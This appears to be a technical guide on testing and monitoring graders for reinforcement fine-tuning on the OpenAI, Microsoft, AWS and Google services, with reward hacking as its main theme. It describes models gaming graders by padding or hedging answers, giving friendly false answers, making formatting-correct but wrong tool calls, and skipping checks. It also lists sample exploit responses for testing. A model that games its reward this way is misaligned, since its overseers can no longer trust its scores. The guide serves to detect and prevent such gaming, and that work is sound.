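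That penalty is enough to discourage padding when the model knows the answer, but not always when it is unsure. Suppose it has narrowed the answer down to two equally likely diseases of the same organ system. Naming one would earn about 0.65 on average, while naming both could earn about 0.8 if the judge treated the extra disease as harmless. The rubric has no rule for responses that give several answers, and none of its seven worked examples includes such a response.

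Some of the rubric's examples are also inconsistent with its rules. For the reference "acute pancreatitis" and the response "pancreatitis", the formula should deduct 0.05 for the missing word "acute", but the worked score of 0.843 includes no deduction. A comment in the rubric calls the penalty optional, which leaves the judge to decide whether to apply it. The example also gives a text similarity of 0.78, while the usual calculation gives 0.67. This changes the score by only about 0.01 because text similarity has little weight. But OpenAI's Python graders can calculate edit distance exactly, so there is no reason to ask a language model to do it.

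After training with the third grader, o4-mini's average score on 100 test cases rose from 0.67 to 0.72 over three runs. OpenAI measured this gain with the same grader it used for training, so the higher score could reflect a new hack. OpenAI acknowledges that some verbosity returned and that review by medical experts is essential. The tuned model also used an average of 1,820 reasoning tokens per question, up from 424. The grader couldn't penalize this increase because it received only the final answer.

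OpenAI also offers a histogram of scores, which it interprets as a sign of stronger medical reasoning because the third grader puts clinical meaning first. The histogram probably doesn't show that grader's scores. In the printed results from the same data, "carotid duplex ultrasound" scores 0.5525 against the reference "carotid doppler". The third grader's formula can't produce a score between 0.505 and 0.715, but the original text-comparison grader gives 0.5525. The histogram also has fewer answers in its top two bins after training, 39 compared with 46. If the histogram shows the original grader's scores, it isn't evidence of better medical reasoning.

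### Limiting length without rewarding short wrong answers

AWS suggests strict length penalties for problems like the patient-case hack. If the grader subtracts points for length, then in a group where every answer is wrong, the shortest one gets the highest reward, and the model learns to give up quickly. Multiplying the score by a length factor avoids this, because wrong answers stay at zero whatever their length.

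The reference answers in OpenAI's dataset vary too much in length for a fixed word limit to have worked. One is a single word, "aspirin", while another describes a burn treatment in 15 words. A limit based on the reference, such as twice its length plus two words, would be more suitable. It would reject the padded aspirin answer, which has seven words against a limit of four, but allow "beta-lactamase production leading to enzymatic inactivation of ampicillin" where the reference is "production of beta-lactamase enzyme". OpenAI considered that answer correct and thought its grader had scored it too low.

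On OpenAI's or Microsoft's service, a Python grader could return 1 or 0 for the length check, and a multigrader could multiply that by the judge's score. The length limit would need testing on other answers, since it fits a handful of published examples. It wouldn't catch "aspirin or heparin", which is only three words long. To stop the model from hedging, the judge would need instructions to give zero to any response that names more than one answer.

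## Testing the grader before training

Customers of all four services can run at least some graders before paying for training. They supply a response and get back a score or an error. This test catches broken graders quickly, but it finds exploitable ones only if the customer already has an exploit to try, because none of the four companies documents a tool that searches for bad responses with high scores.

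### Test calls on the four services

OpenAI's API has two calls for testing a grader, both in alpha. "Validate" checks the grader's configuration without scoring anything. "Run" takes the configuration, one row of data and one response, and returns a reward.

Validation helps catch small mistakes. OpenAI spells the "not equal" text comparison `ne` in one place in its graders guide and `neq` in another. Its API reference lists only `ne`, so validation should reject a grader that uses `neq`.

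A successful validation returns only the configuration. According to OpenAI's API reference, a run returns the total reward, the reward from each part of a multigrader, the running time, the judge's token use and 11 error flags. Three more fields give details of some errors. OpenAI doesn't explain the flags, so the meanings in the last column below are inferred from their names.

| Source of the problem | Error flags | Probable meaning |
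|---|---|---|
| Formula or variables | `formula_parse_error`, `invalid_variable_error` | The formula is malformed, or a variable doesn't exist |
| Judge model | `model_grader_parse_error`, `model_grader_refusal_error`, `model_grader_server_error` | The judge gave no readable score, refused, or was unavailable |
| Python code | `python_grader_runtime_error`, `python_grader_server_error` | The customer's code crashed, or the server running it failed |
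| Response | `sample_parse_error`, `truncated_observation_error` | The response is unreadable or incomplete |
| Other | `unresponsive_reward_error`, `other_error` | The grader didn't reply, or something else went wrong |

Customers need to look at the flags as well as the reward, because a Python grader that crashes produces a score of 0, the same score a wrong answer gets.

OpenAI's sample calls show how to get a score but don't give the expected score. In one, a judge compares the response "0.9" with a reference of 1.0 and is instructed to give 0.5 to answers that are "somewhat similar in meaning", but OpenAI doesn't say whether 0.9 is similar enough. A customer who decides on the expected score before running the test is less likely to accept whatever comes back. The sample uses o4-mini as the judge, so anyone who copies it now probably needs a different model.

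Microsoft added equivalent calls in August 2025. *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Fine-tuning* (Muralidharan, 2025) announced a Validate Grader interface, which lets customers "fail fast", and a Run Grader interface, which scores model outputs. Foundry customers have an extra reason to test unusual responses, such as empty ones or malformed JSON, because a training job fails if the grader raises too many exceptions, according to Microsoft's guide.

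OpenAI and Microsoft customers can also test a Python grader on their own computers. OpenAI shows how to load the grader's code from a file when creating the request, so customers can test the same code locally that the job will use. The local machine should have the same package versions as the service, which OpenAI lists. Customers should test slow graders on the service itself, because both companies stop a grader after two minutes, and OpenAI gives it two processor cores while Microsoft gives it one.

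Google also has a test call, `validateReinforcementTuningReward`. According to Google's *Interface ValidateRewardParameters*, the customer supplies a reward configuration, an example from the data and a sample response before creating a job. A grader on Cloud Run can also return a line of debugging text, which Google Cloud describes as mostly useful with this call. A customer could use that text to report which rule produced the score.

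Customers can easily miss the call. Google Cloud's quickstart goes straight to creating a job without mentioning it, although a job can run for hours or days. Google may cover it on its separate page about reward functions.

Google's customers should test at least one good response and one bad one. Google clips rewards to the range from −1 to 1, so a judge that rated responses from 1 to 5 would give them all a reward of 1, and the model would learn nothing. If the test call applies the same clipping, a good response would earn 1 as expected, and customers would notice the mistake only if they saw a bad response earn 1 too.

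A Bedrock customer's code grader is an ordinary Lambda function, so the customer can test it by invoking it with sample data, though AWS's guide to reward functions for Nova models doesn't describe a test call. In the format AWS documents, the function receives a list of responses with IDs and returns an overall score and any component scores for each ID. A test needs at least two responses to check that each score comes back with the right ID.

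Running the function on Lambda tests its time limit and permissions, which running the same code on a laptop does not. Lambda stops a function after three seconds by default, which may be too short if the function calls a judge model. Customers can raise the limit to 15 minutes. The function also needs permission to call the judge.

Customers who set up a judge through the Bedrock console cannot test its Lambda function before training, because AWS creates the function during training. They can instead send the judge's instructions and some sample answers to the same model by hand, or put the judge in their own Lambda function.

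| Service | Configuration check | Score for a supplied response | Search for bad responses that score well |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Validate | Run | None documented |
| Microsoft Foundry | Validate Grader | Run Grader | None documented |
| Amazon Bedrock | None documented | Customer invokes the Lambda function | None documented |
| Google | `validateReinforcementTuningReward` | Same call | None documented |

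### A multigrader that failed

Customers also rely on examples, which have gaps. In *Request example for multigrader with custom grader in Reinforcement fine tuning*, a question on Microsoft's Q&A site, Su (2025) asked why a Python grader that worked alone always failed when combined with a built-in one. Su wrote that Microsoft's tutorial had no template for combining the two.

Both answers Su received said that the Python grader must define an `input` and a `reference`, but Microsoft's published format has neither field. It does have a `name` field, which Su's Python grader lacked. That may have caused the problem, though nobody in the thread confirmed any explanation. Neither answer mentioned Validate Grader, which Microsoft had announced two months earlier.

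One of the answers included a full example, but it probably wouldn't run. It contains comments, which JSON doesn't allow. Its Python function is written for two strings, but OpenAI's almost identical format passes two dictionaries. If Foundry does the same, the function will crash when it tries to count the words. The model to train in the example is also GPT-5-mini, which Microsoft did not list for RFT in June 2026.

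The thread shows that someone can get stuck on syntax before considering what the grader rewards. A single thread can't show how often customers have such problems, and Su may not be an outside customer, because Su's profile has a Microsoft employee label.

The example's Python grader gives half a point for mentioning "AI Foundry" and half a point for using fewer than 20 words, so the two-word response "AI Foundry" would get full marks whatever the question. The example was meant to illustrate syntax, not to recommend a grader, but once the code ran properly, a test call would return that perfect score without an error.

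### Looking for bad answers that score well

A grader can run without errors and still give high scores to wrong answers, as OpenAI's own Python example shows. It uses approximate text matching to compare the response "fuzzy wuzzy was a bear" with the reference "fuzzy wuzzy had no hair". The matching library's usual formula gives a score of about 0.76, although the two sentences state different facts. The response "fuzzy wuzzy had hair" contradicts the reference but would score 0.95, because every word in it also appears in the reference. OpenAI's call would report that score only if the customer thought to try that response.

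Sampling responses from the base model does not reliably find rare exploits. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a trick that fools the grader. A customer who samples 50 responses has a 5% chance of seeing it. A training step with 512 responses, as in Google's sample job, has a 40% chance of producing it. Over ten such steps the chance is 99%, even before training makes the trick more common.

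It is therefore worth writing some bad answers deliberately. These would expose several of the weaknesses described so far:

| Bad response to try | What a high score would reveal |
|---|---|
| Nothing at all | The grader has an unsafe default score |
| Every possible label in one answer | The grader searches for the right label instead of checking the answer |
| The right answer followed by several wrong ones | Hedging and padding are free |
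| The reference with its meaning reversed | The grader measures shared words |
| The reference answer to another prompt | The grader rewards style or format more than content |

The last test is easy to automate. A script can grade each prompt's reference answer as if it were a response to the next prompt in the file. Nearly all the scores should be low. If the task has only a few labels, the script should skip pairs that have the same label.

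### Checking a judge against ranked answers

OpenAI describes a more systematic test for model graders. The customer writes detailed task prompts, collects answers from models and trusted experts, and records the grade each answer deserves. The grader then scores the same answers, and the customer checks that it ranks them in the same order as the experts. The customer adds new edge cases to the test as they turn up and revises the grader's instructions.

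OpenAI recommends building this test as an eval, but a short script that calls the judge can do the same job.

Suppose a shop is training a model to answer questions about its returns policy, which allows refunds within 30 days. A shopper asks whether they can return a jacket they bought six weeks ago. The advantages are what standard GRPO would assign if the three answers formed a group.

| Answer | Expert's rank | Judge's score | Advantage | Score with revised instructions | New advantage |
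|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No, we only give refunds within 30 days." | 1 | 0.8 | +1.07 | 0.8 | +1.11 |
| "No." | 2 | 0.5 | −1.34 | 0.5 | +0.20 |
| "Yes! Bring your receipt and our staff will gladly arrange a refund." | 3 | 0.7 | +0.27 | 0 | −1.31 |

The judge ranks the best answer first but puts the friendly false one above the curt correct one. A customer who checked only the top answer would miss this. Training on these scores would make the false promise more likely and the correct "No" less likely. The customer could fix this by telling the judge to give zero to any answer that gets the policy wrong. If the judge follows that instruction, the scores will match the expert's order. The customer should then rerun the earlier test cases, in case the new instruction makes the judge score one of them wrongly.

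One question is far too few. A judge that scored at random would put three answers in the right order one time in six.

Judges can also give the same answer different scores on different runs. Suppose two answers differ by 0.05 in their average score, and individual scores vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the scores are normally distributed, a single score for each answer will put the two in the wrong order about 36% of the time. Averaging 16 scores for each answer during testing cuts this to about 8%, but the model will still learn from noisy scores unless the grader also averages several during training.

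OpenAI suggests running several candidate responses through the judge to check that its grading is stable. Customers can't make a reasoning model's output more consistent by lowering its temperature, which controls randomness, because OpenAI doesn't support changing that setting for reasoning models.

A judge that always ranks answers in the right order can still mislead training, as the earlier example of half-right answers showed. The customer should also compare the gaps between the judge's scores with the gaps between the experts' grades.

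The test can also reveal only the flaws that its sample answers expose. If OpenAI had added a few padded answers by hand when it checked its patient-case rubric, it might have caught the flaw before training.

### Baseline checks from AWS

AWS recommends two checks that use the customer's own data, in the best-practices post that HKU SPACE republished. One is to confirm that a response matching the reference answer earns the maximum reward. If it doesn't, the grader is rejecting correct work, possibly because of formatting. For instance, the grader may look for a boxed number when the reference is a bare "990". The customer can easily run this check on every row of the dataset, provided a script first puts each reference into the format the prompt asks for.

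The other is to generate several responses to each prompt from the base model, at a temperature of about 0.6, and confirm that they produce "meaningful reward signals". Because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, the customer should check how much scores vary within each prompt as well as across the dataset.

The two checks catch different faults. OpenAI's graders guide includes a placeholder Python grader that returns 1.0 for every response. It would pass validation, run without errors and give every reference answer full marks, but the base-model check would expose it because every score would be the same.

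Varied scores show that a grader distinguishes between responses, but not that it scores the better ones higher. The "AI Foundry" grader, for example, could produce varied scores on a set of questions about Microsoft's products. To find out what a grader rewards, the customer has to read some of the responses, ideally starting with the highest-scoring ones, because training will reinforce those.

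AWS also advises testing the grader separately with sample prompts and known outputs to check that its scores are stable and meaningful. This is similar to OpenAI's ranked-answer test, but AWS doesn't explain how to collect or rank the outputs. For SageMaker AI, a related service, AWS's *RFT evaluation* adds that test inputs for coding problems should include zero, negative numbers and empty inputs. Otherwise, a grader could give full marks to code that fails on those inputs.

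Of these checks, only the small pilot that AWS recommends might reveal a trick nobody had thought of, because training reinforces whatever scores well. AWS suggests using the pilot to see whether rewards improve measurably. Rewards would also improve if the model had learned to fool the grader, so the customer needs to read the pilot model's highest-scoring answers as well before paying for a full run.

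## Monitoring the training run

During a run, all four services chart the grader's average score, along with other figures about the model and the job. Several of these figures can reveal a broken grader or an unstable run. Reward hacking is harder to spot, because a successful hack raises the reward curves just as real progress does. The customer has to read the model's outputs to tell the two apart.

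### What the services report

Amazon Bedrock documents the most metrics of the four services. As of May 2026, AWS's *Create and manage fine-tuning jobs for Amazon Nova models* listed many, including rewards, response lengths and GPU memory. The table shows the most useful metrics from all four services for judging a run.

| Metric | What it measures | Reported by | Documented warning |
|---|---|---|---|
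| Training reward | Average grader score in one training step | All four | AWS: stuck below 0.15, or increasingly variable |
| Validation reward | Average grader score on the validation split | All four | AWS: falls while training reward rises (overfitting). Microsoft: diverges significantly from training reward (possible hacking) |
| Per-grader reward | Average score from each part of a multigrader | OpenAI | The model may be overfitting to one part |
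| Reasoning tokens | Length of the model's reasoning before its answer | OpenAI, Microsoft | None; both describe a change as a change in behavior |
| Response length | Number of tokens the model generates per response | OpenAI, AWS, Google | AWS: explodes while rewards rise ("verbosity hacking"), or spikes suddenly (a loop or failure) |
| Policy entropy | How evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens | AWS | Near zero: the model repeats one response. High and flat: it isn't learning from the reward |
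| Gradient norm | Overall size of the gradient behind each weight update | AWS | Keeps growing or spikes sharply (unstable training) |
| Grader errors | How often grading fails, and why | OpenAI | Many errors suggest a wrong response format, a misconfigured grader or an outage |

Google may report more than this. The November 2026 version of Google Cloud's quickstart mentions charts for rewards, generation length and "other tuning metrics", and refers customers to a separate page, "Metrics and monitoring", for the full list and how to interpret the metrics.

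AWS also names accuracy on the training and validation sets as a core metric, but it doesn't explain how Bedrock calculates accuracy or include it in the detailed list of metrics. The grader is the only test of correctness the customer gives Bedrock, so the accuracy figure probably comes from the grader too, which would mean it isn't an independent check.

### Reading the reward curves

Training reward jumps around because each step uses different prompts, some harder than others. Validation reward is steadier because its prompts stay the same. OpenAI and Microsoft require a validation file, but AWS makes it optional on Bedrock, so a Bedrock customer who skips it has only the noisier training reward to monitor.

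Even validation reward can be noisy. OpenAI publishes the metrics from step 10 of a real 20-step job, in which the training reward was 0.42 and the validation reward was 0.68. The token counts show that the validation reward came from only 20 responses. If scores ranged from 0 to 1, the standard error of that reward could have been as high as 0.10, and a customer might need about 350 responses to bring it down to 0.025. The validation prompts may also have been easier, since the training responses used 71% more reasoning tokens on average.

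The same job shows that the overall reward can differ from the per-grader reward even when there is only one grader. OpenAI reports 0.447 for the grader but 0.422 overall. It doesn't explain the difference, but the figures would fit a batch of 510 responses in which 501 were graded and the other nine counted as −1 each. The grader's error counts are all zero. A customer who sees such a gap should look for responses that never reached the grader, perhaps because the model ran out of tokens.

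With a multigrader, the per-grader figures show which part of the score is improving. Suppose that in OpenAI's security task, the share of correct verdicts stays at 0.60 while the judge model's average score for explanations climbs from 0.50 to 0.90. The overall reward rises from 0.55 to 0.75, entirely because of the explanation scores. The explanations may be better, or the model may only have learned to produce what the judge scores highly. Reading a few of them should show which.

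AWS's threshold of 0.15 is harder to use because AWS gives it as general advice, not tied to any model or run, and its meaning depends on the grader's scale. A reward of 0.15 means that 15% of responses pass if the grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, but 57.5% if it gives 1 and −1. A plateau below 0.15 usually means that the model has stopped learning, whereas a model that has found an effective hack will normally score much higher.

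AWS's warning about increasing variance can also mislead. With pass/fail scoring, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. If the pass rate rises from 5% to 50%, the variance rises from about 0.05 to 0.25, even though the model is improving as the customer wanted. Growing variance is more worrying when the average isn't improving, or when similar responses to the same prompt get very different scores.

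AWS's best-practices post, which HKU SPACE republished, gives an example of a healthy run on the GSM8K math problems. Training reward rose from about 0.5 to between 0.8 and 0.9. Validation reward climbed steeply for about 40 steps and then leveled off near 0.88. A separate AWS walkthrough, summarized in AWS News Feed's *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026), reports a rise from 0.56 to between 0.85 and 0.97 on the same dataset.

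In its best-practices post, AWS takes the match between the two curves as a sign that the model was generalizing instead of memorizing. The match is good evidence against overfitting, but not against a hack that works on every prompt. A better reason to trust this run is that code can check the answers to math problems, which makes the reward harder to fake.

### Length and entropy

In the healthy run, average response length fell from roughly 625 tokens to 400, which AWS interprets as more efficient reasoning. AWS also considers a gradual increase healthy in reasoning tasks, so a customer can't tell whether a run is healthy from the direction of the length curve alone. AWS associates reward hacking with a rapid increase in length together with rising rewards.

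OpenAI and Microsoft are more cautious about reasoning tokens. Both note that a model may learn to use fewer for the same reward, or more for a higher reward. OpenAI adds that the average number of reasoning tokens often changes drastically during training. Longer reasoning costs more but may produce better answers, so it makes sense not to call it a hack.

Padding in the answer itself is hard to detect with either measure. In OpenAI's sample job, the average response had 3,376 tokens, nearly all of them reasoning. If the model had started adding 30 unnecessary tokens to every answer, total length would have risen by less than 1%, and the reasoning-token chart wouldn't have changed. The padding in the patient-case experiment could have grown without much effect on either chart.

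The average length of the prompts sent to the judge model would show the padding better. OpenAI reports this metric mainly so that customers can track usage. Each prompt contains the judge's instructions, which stay the same throughout the run, and usually the answer from the model being trained. On the validation split, the reference answers also stay the same, so any increase must come from the model's answers. In the sample job, the judge's prompts averaged 241 tokens, and another 30 tokens per answer would have raised that by 12%.

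Bedrock customers should also compare the maximum response length with the limit they set for the job. If the longest responses keep hitting the limit, the average will understate how long responses would be without it.

AWS reports that policy entropy in its GSM8K run stayed between 0.8 and 1.1, and calls this healthy exploration. Those numbers come from one run on one kind of task. AWS doesn't give a formula, but entropy is usually −Σ p ln p over the possible next tokens, averaged over the response. By that definition, the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two or three equally likely tokens.

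The healthy range for entropy can vary widely between tasks. If the model only has to answer "yes", "no" or "needs review", a well-trained model should be nearly certain of its answer, so low entropy is a sign of success. But a model that has learned to give the same exploitative answer to every prompt would also have low entropy. A customer can quickly tell the two apart by checking whether the answers still vary between prompts. Normal entropy doesn't rule out hacking, since a model can pad its answers in many different ways.

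The gradient norm mainly helps find technical problems. AWS links sustained growth or extreme spikes in the norm to the learning rate, the scale of the rewards or numerical instability.

### When the grader fails

OpenAI explains several of its grader errors in more detail here than in the reference for its test call. A parse error often means the model didn't produce valid JSON or follow the required format, and a small percentage of these errors is normal early in training. An error from the judge's server can mean that OpenAI has a problem, that the customer has misconfigured the judge, or that the customer has chosen a model their organization can't use. If a Python grader fails often enough, OpenAI stops the job and shows the customer some of the error messages.

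A grader can also fail without producing any errors. Microsoft found this while testing RFT on math problems, according to the copy of its fine-tuning skill on SkillsMP. The grader looked for a field called `reference_answer`, but the data file called it `answer`, so the grader received an empty string and gave every response 0. The reward chart shows zero in such a case, but if the grader combines several scores, the others can hide the problem.

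The first reward in the run is worth checking against the base model's score from before training. If the two differ a lot, the job may be using the wrong fields or a different response format. Microsoft's skill also warns about pass rates of 0% or 100% at the first step, which can come from a broken grader or from a task that is too hard or too easy.

Failed calls to Microsoft's endpoint grader can distort the average reward. According to Microsoft's *Agentic Reinforcement fine-tuning*, written for a private preview, the service retries a failed call up to three times and then discards the response. If the customer's grader tends to crash on bad responses, the average may include only the better ones. Customers should therefore count failed calls on their own server.

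### Documented signs of reward hacking

AWS gives the clearest sign of reward hacking in its best-practices post: training rewards climb steadily while human evaluation scores fall or level off. This closely matches the definition, but the customer has to arrange the human evaluation, and AWS doesn't say how often to do it. A simple version is to show a reviewer two responses to the same prompt, one from early in the run and one from later, without revealing which is which. If the later responses earn much higher rewards but the reviewer doesn't prefer them, the customer should examine the grader.

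Microsoft also described signs of reward hacking in its April 2026 blog post. One is that evaluation scores improve while the visible quality of the output gets worse. Another is that responses meet the grader's criteria without doing what the customer intended. Microsoft's example is a tool call that passes a pattern check but is wrong in meaning. For instance, if a customer asks for a refund on order 1182 and the model calls the refund tool with a correctly formatted number for a different order, a grader that checks only the format would give it full marks.

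Microsoft tells customers to inspect outputs and metrics throughout training instead of waiting for the final scores. This is better than relying on diverging reward curves, the only sign of hacking that Microsoft mentions in its main RFT guide.

The reward-hacking file in Microsoft's fine-tuning skill covers "grader alignment, monitoring, iteration". According to the skill's main file, reward hacking is "the #1 RFT failure mode" and is guaranteed if the training grader differs from the evaluation grader. The symptom it gives is a "train-val gap" of more than 0.10.

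Foundry calculates training reward and validation reward with the same grader, so using a different grader for a later evaluation can't create a gap between them. The figure makes more sense as a gap between the training grader's score and the score from a separate evaluation. Even then, the gap's growth during training is more informative than its size at any one point.

A flawed grader doesn't always lead to hacking, so the claim that hacking is guaranteed is also too strong. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes many variations of a reinforcement learning experiment that compared rewards from an exploitable verifier with rewards from a secure one. Models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt explicitly told them to look for hacks. More capable models might have learned faster, since EleutherAI found that Llama models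 were comparatively poor at finding exploits even when asked.

To fix this, Microsoft proposes using identical grading logic for training and evaluation, or using endpoint graders. Training on the evaluation grader should help if it is the better one, but once both graders are the same, the evaluation can no longer reveal a hack. In Microsoft's experiment, which used a code check for training and a judge model for evaluation, using the code check for both would have closed the gap between training and evaluation scores without improving the programs.

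### Access to the responses

Customers can spot most of these signs only by reading what the model wrote. OpenAI made this easy by saving records in Evals at each validation step. Customers could compare the last step with earlier ones to see how the model's behavior had changed. OpenAI also suggested using these records to find responses that the grader scored too leniently or too harshly.

Microsoft added a similar feature in August 2025. *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Finetuning* (GinaLee, 2025) announced a public preview of "RFT observability", which creates a linked evaluation when a job starts and shows prompts, responses and grades at each checkpoint. Before that, customers could evaluate a model only after the run ended, and a bad grader or unexpected behavior such as reward hacking could waste much of their budget. By June 2026, Microsoft's main guide included the feature under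 the name "automatic evaluations". Microsoft recommends it there for deciding when to stop a run but doesn't mention that it can help detect reward hacking.

Both features cover only validation responses, which can delay the discovery of a new trick. In OpenAI's sample job, the model generated 510 training responses in one step but only 20 validation responses. If 1% of responses contained a trick, the training batch would almost certainly include at least one example, but the validation sample would have only an 18% chance of including any. That chance would reach 99% once 20% of responses contained the trick, but by then training would already have reinforced it many times.

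A customer who hosts the grader can potentially see every response it scores. On Bedrock, AWS sends a Lambda grader the full conversation, including the model's response, along with any metadata from the data file. The function can log all of this before returning a score. The documented input doesn't include the training step, so the log should record the time. The input also has no field that separates training prompts from validation prompts, but the customer can add a label to the metadata, which the grader should ignore when scoring.

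AWS doesn't describe a way to add logging to the function it creates when customers set up a judge through the Bedrock console. This is another reason for customers to put the judge in their own Lambda function.

Google customers with a grader on Cloud Run should be able to log responses in the same way, since they run the web service that receives them. Microsoft's endpoint grader receives the response, the full row of data and an ID that links the response to its tool calls. Python graders on OpenAI and Foundry can't send responses to an outside log because they have no network access.

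| Service | Responses the customer can see during a run | How |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Validation responses | Evals, until OpenAI began closing it |
| Microsoft Foundry | Validation responses; every graded response with an endpoint grader (private preview) | Linked evaluation, or the customer's own log |
| Amazon Bedrock | Every graded response, if the customer wrote the Lambda function | The customer's own log |
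| Google | Probably every graded response, if the grader runs on Cloud Run | The customer's own log |

Nobody will read hundreds of responses per step, but a log lets reviewers choose which ones to read. High-scoring responses to prompts on which the model used to score badly are a good start. A script can also count features that might indicate reward hacking, such as answers that contain more than one label. Logging problems, such as a full disk or a slow database, shouldn't be able to make the grader fail.

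Agents that use tools need a record of their actions as well as their final answers, as AWS argues in a post about training agents on SageMaker AI, a separate service from Bedrock. An agent that can act in more ways has more ways to satisfy the reward without doing the task. For jobs with tools, Microsoft reports the number of calls to each tool, the average tokens per call, how long the tools take and how many errors they return. In Microsoft's escalation example, if calls to the availability tool fall toward zero while the reward rises, the agent has probably learned to skip checking whether a colleague is free.

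### Recording a score without rewarding it

Customers can also follow EleutherAI's approach and track a second score that has no effect on training, which could come from a stricter judge model or a simple check on answer length. If the reward keeps rising while a stricter score stays flat or falls, the model may be exploiting the difference between them.

On OpenAI's service, a customer could track a check without rewarding the model for passing it by adding it to a multigrader with a weight of zero. For the security task, the formula might be `0.5 * compliant + 0.5 * explanation + 0 * short_enough`. OpenAI charts each grader separately, so the customer would still see the results of the length check. The same formula should work on Foundry, although Microsoft's main guide doesn't list per-grader rewards among its metrics. Customers should test the formula first, since an error in the extra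 grader could still affect the reward.

Bedrock appears to have a field for this purpose, but AWS doesn't explain it. Each component score that a Lambda grader returns has the type "Reward" or "Metric". The names suggest that Bedrock records a "Metric" without counting it toward the reward. But AWS's only example has a "Reward" of 0.9, a "Metric" of 0.8 and an overall score of 0.85, which is their average. If AWS averaged them to get the overall score, the "Metric" did affect the reward.

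The customer's function calculates the overall score, so the safest approach is to leave the second score out of that calculation. If Bedrock trains only on the overall score, as the field's name (`aggregate_reward_score`) suggests, the label won't matter. AWS's list of charts doesn't mention individual components, so the customer should also log the second score.

### Pausing and stopping

Bedrock stops a job by default when validation metrics level off. This saves money when a model has stopped improving, but it offers little protection against hacking, because the job will continue as long as the model's score keeps rising, even if hacking is the cause. AWS's *Monitoring RFT training*, which covers SageMaker AI, lists worsening validation performance and an exhausted budget among the reasons to stop, but a successful hack might not make validation performance worse.

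The interval between validation runs limits how quickly a customer can react. Bedrock usually validates every 10 steps on large datasets, while Google's sample job validates every five and Microsoft's agent example every three. In the small GSM8K experiment that rewarded only formatting, the model lost most of its accuracy within 20 steps. At Bedrock's usual interval, a customer would have had only one or two validation results by then.

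OpenAI lets customers pause a job, test the current checkpoint on other prompts and resume if the results look good. The checkpoint has to pass a safety screening before they can use it. In Microsoft's private preview for agents, customers couldn't pause GPT-5 jobs, and the automatic pause at $5,000 was switched off, so they had to watch their own spending.

If the responses show reward hacking, resuming the job with the same grader will probably make it worse. The customer should fix the grader and start a new job from the base model or, where the service allows it, from a checkpoint saved before the hacking appeared.

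## Held-out evaluation and the choice of model to deploy

When a run ends, the customer has to decide whether the tuned model is better than the original and which checkpoint to deploy. The validation reward comes from prompts the model never trained on, but the training grader also produces that score, so it is not an independent check. An independent evaluation uses human reviewers or a test that never served as the reward.

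### New prompts with the same grader

Validation catches memorization because a memorized answer rarely fits a new prompt. This works only if the validation prompts differ in substance from the training prompts. If a customer randomly splits a file of support tickets that contains the same complaint several times, copies will probably land in both the training and validation sets, and memorization will raise the reward on both.

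A hack that works on every prompt raises both the training reward and the validation reward, however well the customer splits the data. Suppose the grader marks each response pass or fail, and a run ends with a training reward of 0.85 and a validation reward of 0.84. An expert then reads 100 randomly chosen validation responses and accepts 42. The two rewards differ by 0.01, but the validation reward is 0.42 higher than the expert's acceptance rate. The 95% margin of error on that rate is 1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 / 100), or about 0.10, so sampling error can't explain the 0.42 gap.

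Microsoft tells customers to suspect hacking if the reward curves "diverge significantly", but that rule would not flag this run. Microsoft doesn't define "significantly", but no threshold would solve the problem. If the validation reward came from 100 responses, chance alone could easily shift it by 0.07, so a threshold low enough to flag this run would also flag most healthy ones.

A larger validation set wouldn't help either. With 1,000 responses, the margin of error on the validation reward would shrink to about 0.02, but the customer would still be measuring the wrong quantity.

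If the grader passed 84 of the same 100 responses, the expert rejected at least 42 of those 84. The customer should read these first, because they show what the grader fails to penalize.

A gap this large shows that the grader is too lenient, but it doesn't show that training made the problem worse. To find out whether it did, the customer also needs both scores for the base model. Two very different runs could end with the same figures:

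| | Grader's pass rate, base → tuned | Expert's pass rate, base → tuned | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.45 → 0.84 | 0.40 → 0.42 | Reward hacking |
| Run B | 0.52 → 0.84 | 0.10 → 0.42 | Real improvement, scored by a lenient grader |

The customer in run B should still fix the grader, but has a much better model than before. In run A, the expert's figure barely changed. If the expert judged 100 responses from each model, and the two models were given different prompts, the margin of error on that change would be about 0.14. Giving both models the same prompts usually narrows it. For example, if the expert's verdicts differed on only 22 of the 100 prompts, it would be about 0.09. Either way, quality clearly rose by much less than the reward.

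With a grader that gives partial credit, an average reward of 0.84 doesn't mean that 84% of responses succeed, so the customer should compare how the average reward and the success rate each changed during training instead of subtracting one from the other.

The expert's figure also depends on which expert judges the responses. OpenAI advises customers to check, before using RFT, that qualified experts working independently reach the same answers, and this check is also useful at the end. If a second expert would accept 70 of the 100 responses, the two experts disagree about what counts as success, and a better grader alone won't resolve their disagreement.

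### What the services require and recommend

| Service | Validation data | Documented dataset limits | Advice on independent evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Required | 50,000 training examples, 1,000 validation examples | Compare grader scores with expert human evaluation |
| Microsoft Foundry | Required | None in the main guide | None in the main guide |
| Amazon Bedrock | Optional | 100–10,000 training examples | Compare training rewards with human evaluation scores |
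| Google | Included in the sample job; not marked as required or optional | On a separate page | None in the overview or quickstart; optional evaluation service |

OpenAI's naming could mislead customers about what they have tested. In its main guide, OpenAI asks for a "test dataset", but the job request lists the same file as `validation_file`. OpenAI also uses that file's scores to decide which checkpoints to keep. The best of several noisy scores tends to be partly luck, so the file isn't a clean test, even for memorization. For paused jobs, OpenAI suggests evaluating the checkpoint on "a held-out test set", which should be a third file, separate from the training and validation files.

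OpenAI's graders guide has the clearest advice of the four. To detect hacking, OpenAI recommends comparing the scores a model gets from model graders with those it gets from human experts. A model that scores high with the graders but low with the experts may have learned to exploit the grader. OpenAI doesn't say how many responses the experts should read or how large a difference matters. It wrote that it intended to make this kind of hacking easier to detect during training, but the same page now carries a notice that OpenAI is deprecating graders, so customers probably shouldn't wait for that improvement.

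OpenAI gives weaker advice in its main guide. It tells customers that the average validation reward should give them "a decent idea" of the model's performance by the end of the job. In the illustrative case, that estimate would be wrong by a factor of two. After warning about reward hacking, OpenAI also advises customers to inspect the model's behavior on a representative set of prompts.

AWS advises customers to look for training rewards that climb while human scores fall or level off. This requires human scores from at least two points in the run, and it is better than a single comparison at the end because it can distinguish run A from run B. The base model can serve as the first point, so customers don't need to interrupt the job.

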